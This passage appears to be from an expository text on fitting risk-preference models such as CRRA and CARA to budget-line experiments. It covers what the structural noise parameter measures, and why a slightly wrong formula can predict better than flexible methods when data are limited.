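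The money metric fit's overall advantage is statistically clear if we treat all 1,827 answers as independent, but one person's nine answers are not independent, so it is safer to count people. For 103 subjects, one of the two methods predicted at least seven of the nine choices. That method was the money metric fit for 61 subjects and least squares for 42. Among the 150 subjects whom neither fit described as attracted to small risks, the counts were 38 for the money metric fit and 30 for least squares, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

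People who like some risks never choose nearly safe portfolios from a budget line, so their choices reveal little about how they value such portfolios, and the fitting methods give different estimates. Halevy and colleagues consider a subject who secures 10 tokens in each state and bets the rest on the cheaper asset. For such choices, least squares gave γ = 0.92 and ρ = 1.55, while the money metric index gave γ = 0.57 and ρ = 0.40. An even chance of 30 or 60 tokens is worth 56 tokens under the first fit and 46 under the second. So the same formula can give very different predictions depending on how a researcher fits it.

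### What the noise parameter measures

Most researchers who fit CRRA also estimate how random a person's choices are, and often treat the result as a measure of carelessness. Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi (2026), in *What Does Structural Noise Measure?*, tested this interpretation with data from four budget-line experiments: the Berkeley group with equal odds, the Dutch panel, the British Columbia experiment and a study of 218 people donating to strangers in Iran's kidney market.

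They fitted the CRRA model with disappointment aversion to each person, using a logit model in which

probability of choosing a bundle ∝ e^(U/(Sσ)).

Here U is the bundle's utility and S is the standard deviation of utility among the bundles available in that round, so rescaling U doesn't affect the choice probabilities. A higher σ means more random choices. A logit model needs a finite menu, which comes from the GRID method.

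As expected, people whose choices were less consistent had higher noise. A CCEI that was 0.10 lower went with a σ about 0.10 higher. But when Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi split each person's total misfit into its two components, both predicted noise:

- One more percentage point of inconsistency went with a σ about 0.019 higher.
- One more percentage point of extra cost from the assumed family went with a σ about 0.023 higher.

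The similar sizes suggest that σ roughly follows total misfit, whatever its source. Among 208 people whose choices showed no inconsistency, the extra misfit from the functional form still strongly predicted σ.

They then estimated the relationship from 235 people in three of the experiments and used it to predict noise for 535 subjects in the Dutch panel. The R-squared was 0.816 with both components and 0.330 with inconsistency alone, where 1 would be a perfect prediction and 0 would be no better than predicting the Dutch average for everyone.

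Some of this accuracy is almost guaranteed, because the noise parameter and the money metric index both measure how badly the same model fits the same choices, and the two components add up to the index. The result is still useful because the relationship held in a different population, but it doesn't establish whether the model's formula or undetected mistakes caused the extra misfit.

A simulation provides cleaner evidence because the researchers knew how each simulated subject chose. They used the Berkeley budget lines and added just enough random error to give each choice rule the same average CCEI.

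| How the simulated subjects chose | Average σ at a CCEI of 0.97 | Average σ at a CCEI of 0.88 |
|---|---|---|
| CRRA with disappointment aversion | 0.034 | 0.121 |
| CRRA with expected utility | 0.042 | 0.106 |
| Secure up to 10 tokens, then bet the rest on the cheaper asset | 0.217 | 0.279 |

The fitted model includes expected utility as a special case, so the first two rows are similar. It can't reproduce the ten-token rule, so people who followed that rule fairly consistently looked noisier than much less consistent people whose preferences matched the model. The wrong formula distorted the rule-followers' estimated curvature as well as their noise parameter. Curvature averaged 0.545 for those who were fairly consistent, compared with 0.288 for the simulated subjects with disappointment aversion.

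### Comparing groups by noise

The average σ was 0.200 in the Dutch panel and 0.096 among the British Columbia students. The Dutch subjects were less consistent, with an average CCEI of 0.88 compared with 0.98, but the formula may also suit them less well, so the higher σ does not show that they were twice as careless. By the estimates above, a gap of 0.10 in σ could come from about 5.3 more percentage points of inconsistency, about 4.4 more points of extra cost, or a mixture.

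A separate measure of consistency, such as the CCEI, can help tell these explanations apart. In the Dutch and Iranian data, people who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of cognitive ability had a σ 0.031 lower. When Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi compared people with the same CCEI, the difference fell to 0.007. The higher σ among people with lower scores therefore seems to reflect mainly less consistent choices in these data. Cognitive ability had no clear relationship with estimated risk aversion.

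Noise also varies with estimated risk aversion. Average σ was 0.281 in the quarter of people with the lowest estimates and 0.074 in the quarter with the highest. The model estimates σ and risk aversion from the same choices, so some of this pattern may come from the estimation. Even so, two groups with different average risk aversion will probably also differ in noise. This can affect which group a logit model predicts will choose the safer option more often, as in the reversals between Anne and Bob.

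Even the ranking of people by noise depends on technical choices. When Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi replaced the GRID menus in two of the experiments with 100 evenly spaced points on each budget line, the new σ had a correlation of only 0.56 with the old one, though noise still rose with both components of misfit. They obtained usable estimates for only 906 of the 1,650 people, mostly because the estimation did not converge for the others. Their main results held when they included most of the people they had excluded.

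A researcher who finds one group noisier should therefore compare the groups on both their CCEI and how well the formula fits them. If the groups are equally consistent but the formula fits one worse, calling that group careless would be a mistake.

### Why a wrong curve can predict better

A wrong formula gives predictions that are off even with unlimited data. But it has few coefficients, so each observed choice helps to predict all the others. A flexible method can fit a person's actual behaviour more closely, but it also fits their random mistakes, which matters most when there are few observed choices.

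Suppose a person chooses holdings for two equally likely states at five relative prices, whose logarithms are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Each price appears equally often, and the log ratio of the holdings chosen each time contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Two researchers want to predict this log ratio at the middle price. One assumes no functional form and averages the log ratios chosen at that price. The other fits the CRRA demand equation to the choices at all five prices. The true relationship is not quite CRRA, so the second researcher's prediction would be off by 0.1 even without random errors.

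| Number of choices | Typical error, separate average | Typical error, CRRA |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 500 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The typical error is the square root of the average squared error. With 25 choices, the separate average uses five of them, and its typical error is 0.5/√5, or about 0.22. CRRA uses all 25 and has a random error of 0.09, so it predicts better even though its formula is wrong. The separate average becomes more accurate than CRRA only after about 105 choices, more than twice as many as in a typical budget-line experiment.

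Assuming concavity alone lies between these extremes. It requires people to buy relatively less of an asset when its relative price rises and the budget line still passes through the same safe portfolio, but it doesn't fix the shape of the relationship between prices and holdings. This requirement makes choices at one price informative about choices at others, so a nonparametric method that uses it would need fewer choices to predict as well as CRRA.

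With enough data, a flexible method should do better than one that assumes a formula. *Recovering utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) gives conditions under which estimates of a utility function approach the true one as the number of choices grows, without assuming a formula. Even if only one utility function fits a person's complete preferences, functions that fit ever larger sets of choices can fail to approach it. Most standard models of choice under uncertainty avoid this problem when the outcomes are sums of money, because we can assume that people prefer an option that pays more in every state. The estimates still approach the true function if people make mistakes, as long as they are always more likely to choose the better option than the worse one, by at least some fixed margin. But these results concern large numbers of choices, and most experiments have a few dozen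 per person.

### How much prediction a formula gives up

Zrill (2024), in *(Non-)Parametric Recoverability of Preferences and Choice Prediction*, compared a popular parametric model of choice under risk with nonparametric bounds on people's indifference curves. The two-part experiment was adaptive, so later questions depended on a subject's earlier answers.

In an earlier example, a subject with 12 to spend at prices (1, 2) bought (8, 2), with equally likely states. A sure 4 tokens would also have cost 12, so the subject values (8, 2) at 4 or more. If they dislike risk and don't care which state pays, they value it at no more than 5, its average payoff. CRRA fitted to this one choice gives a value of exactly 4.5, so it predicts that the subject would choose a sure 4.6 over (8, 2) but turn down a sure 4.4. The bounds allow the subject to take or turn down either amount, though more choices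 narrow them.

Zrill treats the predictive success of the bounds as roughly the best any model could achieve, and finds that the parametric model predicts almost as well. This supports using simple formulas for prediction, and is consistent with the reasoning above that a slightly wrong curve may lose little when data are limited. It doesn't imply that the estimated coefficients are correct, because two curves with quite different coefficients can predict the same answers to most questions.

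A model can also fit well because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. Chambers and colleagues mention that Drew Fudenberg, Wayne Gao and Annie Liang have proposed measures of how rich a theory is. Researchers can test how restrictive a model is by generating artificial behaviour at random and seeing how well the model fits it. If it fits the artificial behaviour nearly as well as real choices, its success with real choices is weak evidence for the model.

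Simulations by Dembo and colleagues showed that expected utility without concavity rules out little when there are only two assets. CRRA with disappointment aversion rules out more, since it couldn't reproduce the ten-token rule even with two free coefficients.

A restrictive model may still miss much of what people do. Researchers can measure this by its completeness:

completeness = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error).

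The baseline is a simple prediction, such as that everyone divides their budget equally. If its average error is 20 tokens, the model's is 8 and the lowest achievable is 5, the model eliminates 12 of the 15 tokens of avoidable error, so its completeness is 80 percent. No model could eliminate the remaining 5 tokens of error using the same information. Researchers have to estimate the lowest achievable error, for example with a flexible statistical method. If that method predicts badly, the model will look more complete than it is.

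A formula is useful when it is both nearly complete, meaning it captures most of the predictable behaviour, and restrictive, meaning it excludes many patterns that people could have shown but didn't. Good fit alone can't establish that a formula has both properties.

### Similar choices and other stakes

All of these comparisons use choices over about the same sums of money as the choices used to fit the model. A formula can do well on them and still predict poorly at other stakes, as in the earlier extrapolation example.

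The money metric lets us compare the sizes of the errors. Suppose a person with logarithmic utility chooses 50 and 25 tokens on the budget line with intercepts of 100 and 50 tokens. A researcher who fits CARA utility to this choice gets a perfect fit with A = 0.0277. The table shows the portfolios the two functions predict on other budget lines with the same relative price, and how much of the budget the person would waste, by their own preferences, if they chose the CARA portfolio.

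| Budget line | Logarithmic utility | CARA, A = 0.0277 | Waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 tokens to 40 | (40, 20) | (43.3, 18.3) | 0.3% |
| 100 tokens to 50 | (50, 25) | (50, 25) | 0 |
| 1,000 tokens to 500 | (500, 250) | (350, 325) | 4.6% |

On the line from 80 tokens to 40, the CARA prediction is nearly as good as the person's real choice, and ordinary mistakes would easily hide the difference. At ten times the stakes, a researcher using CARA would predict an almost safe portfolio for someone who in fact takes a substantial risk.

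More choices at the original stakes would help distinguish the two functions, but they would not show whether the curve changes shape at higher stakes. A flexible method has no advantage at those stakes, because it has no data there either.

An experimenter can test a formula by fitting it at one level of stakes and predicting choices at another. The British Columbia experiment used two budget levels, so it would allow a limited version of this test. But no budget line extended beyond 100 tokens, worth 50 Canadian dollars, so even a successful prediction would be weak evidence of how the same people would invest their savings.
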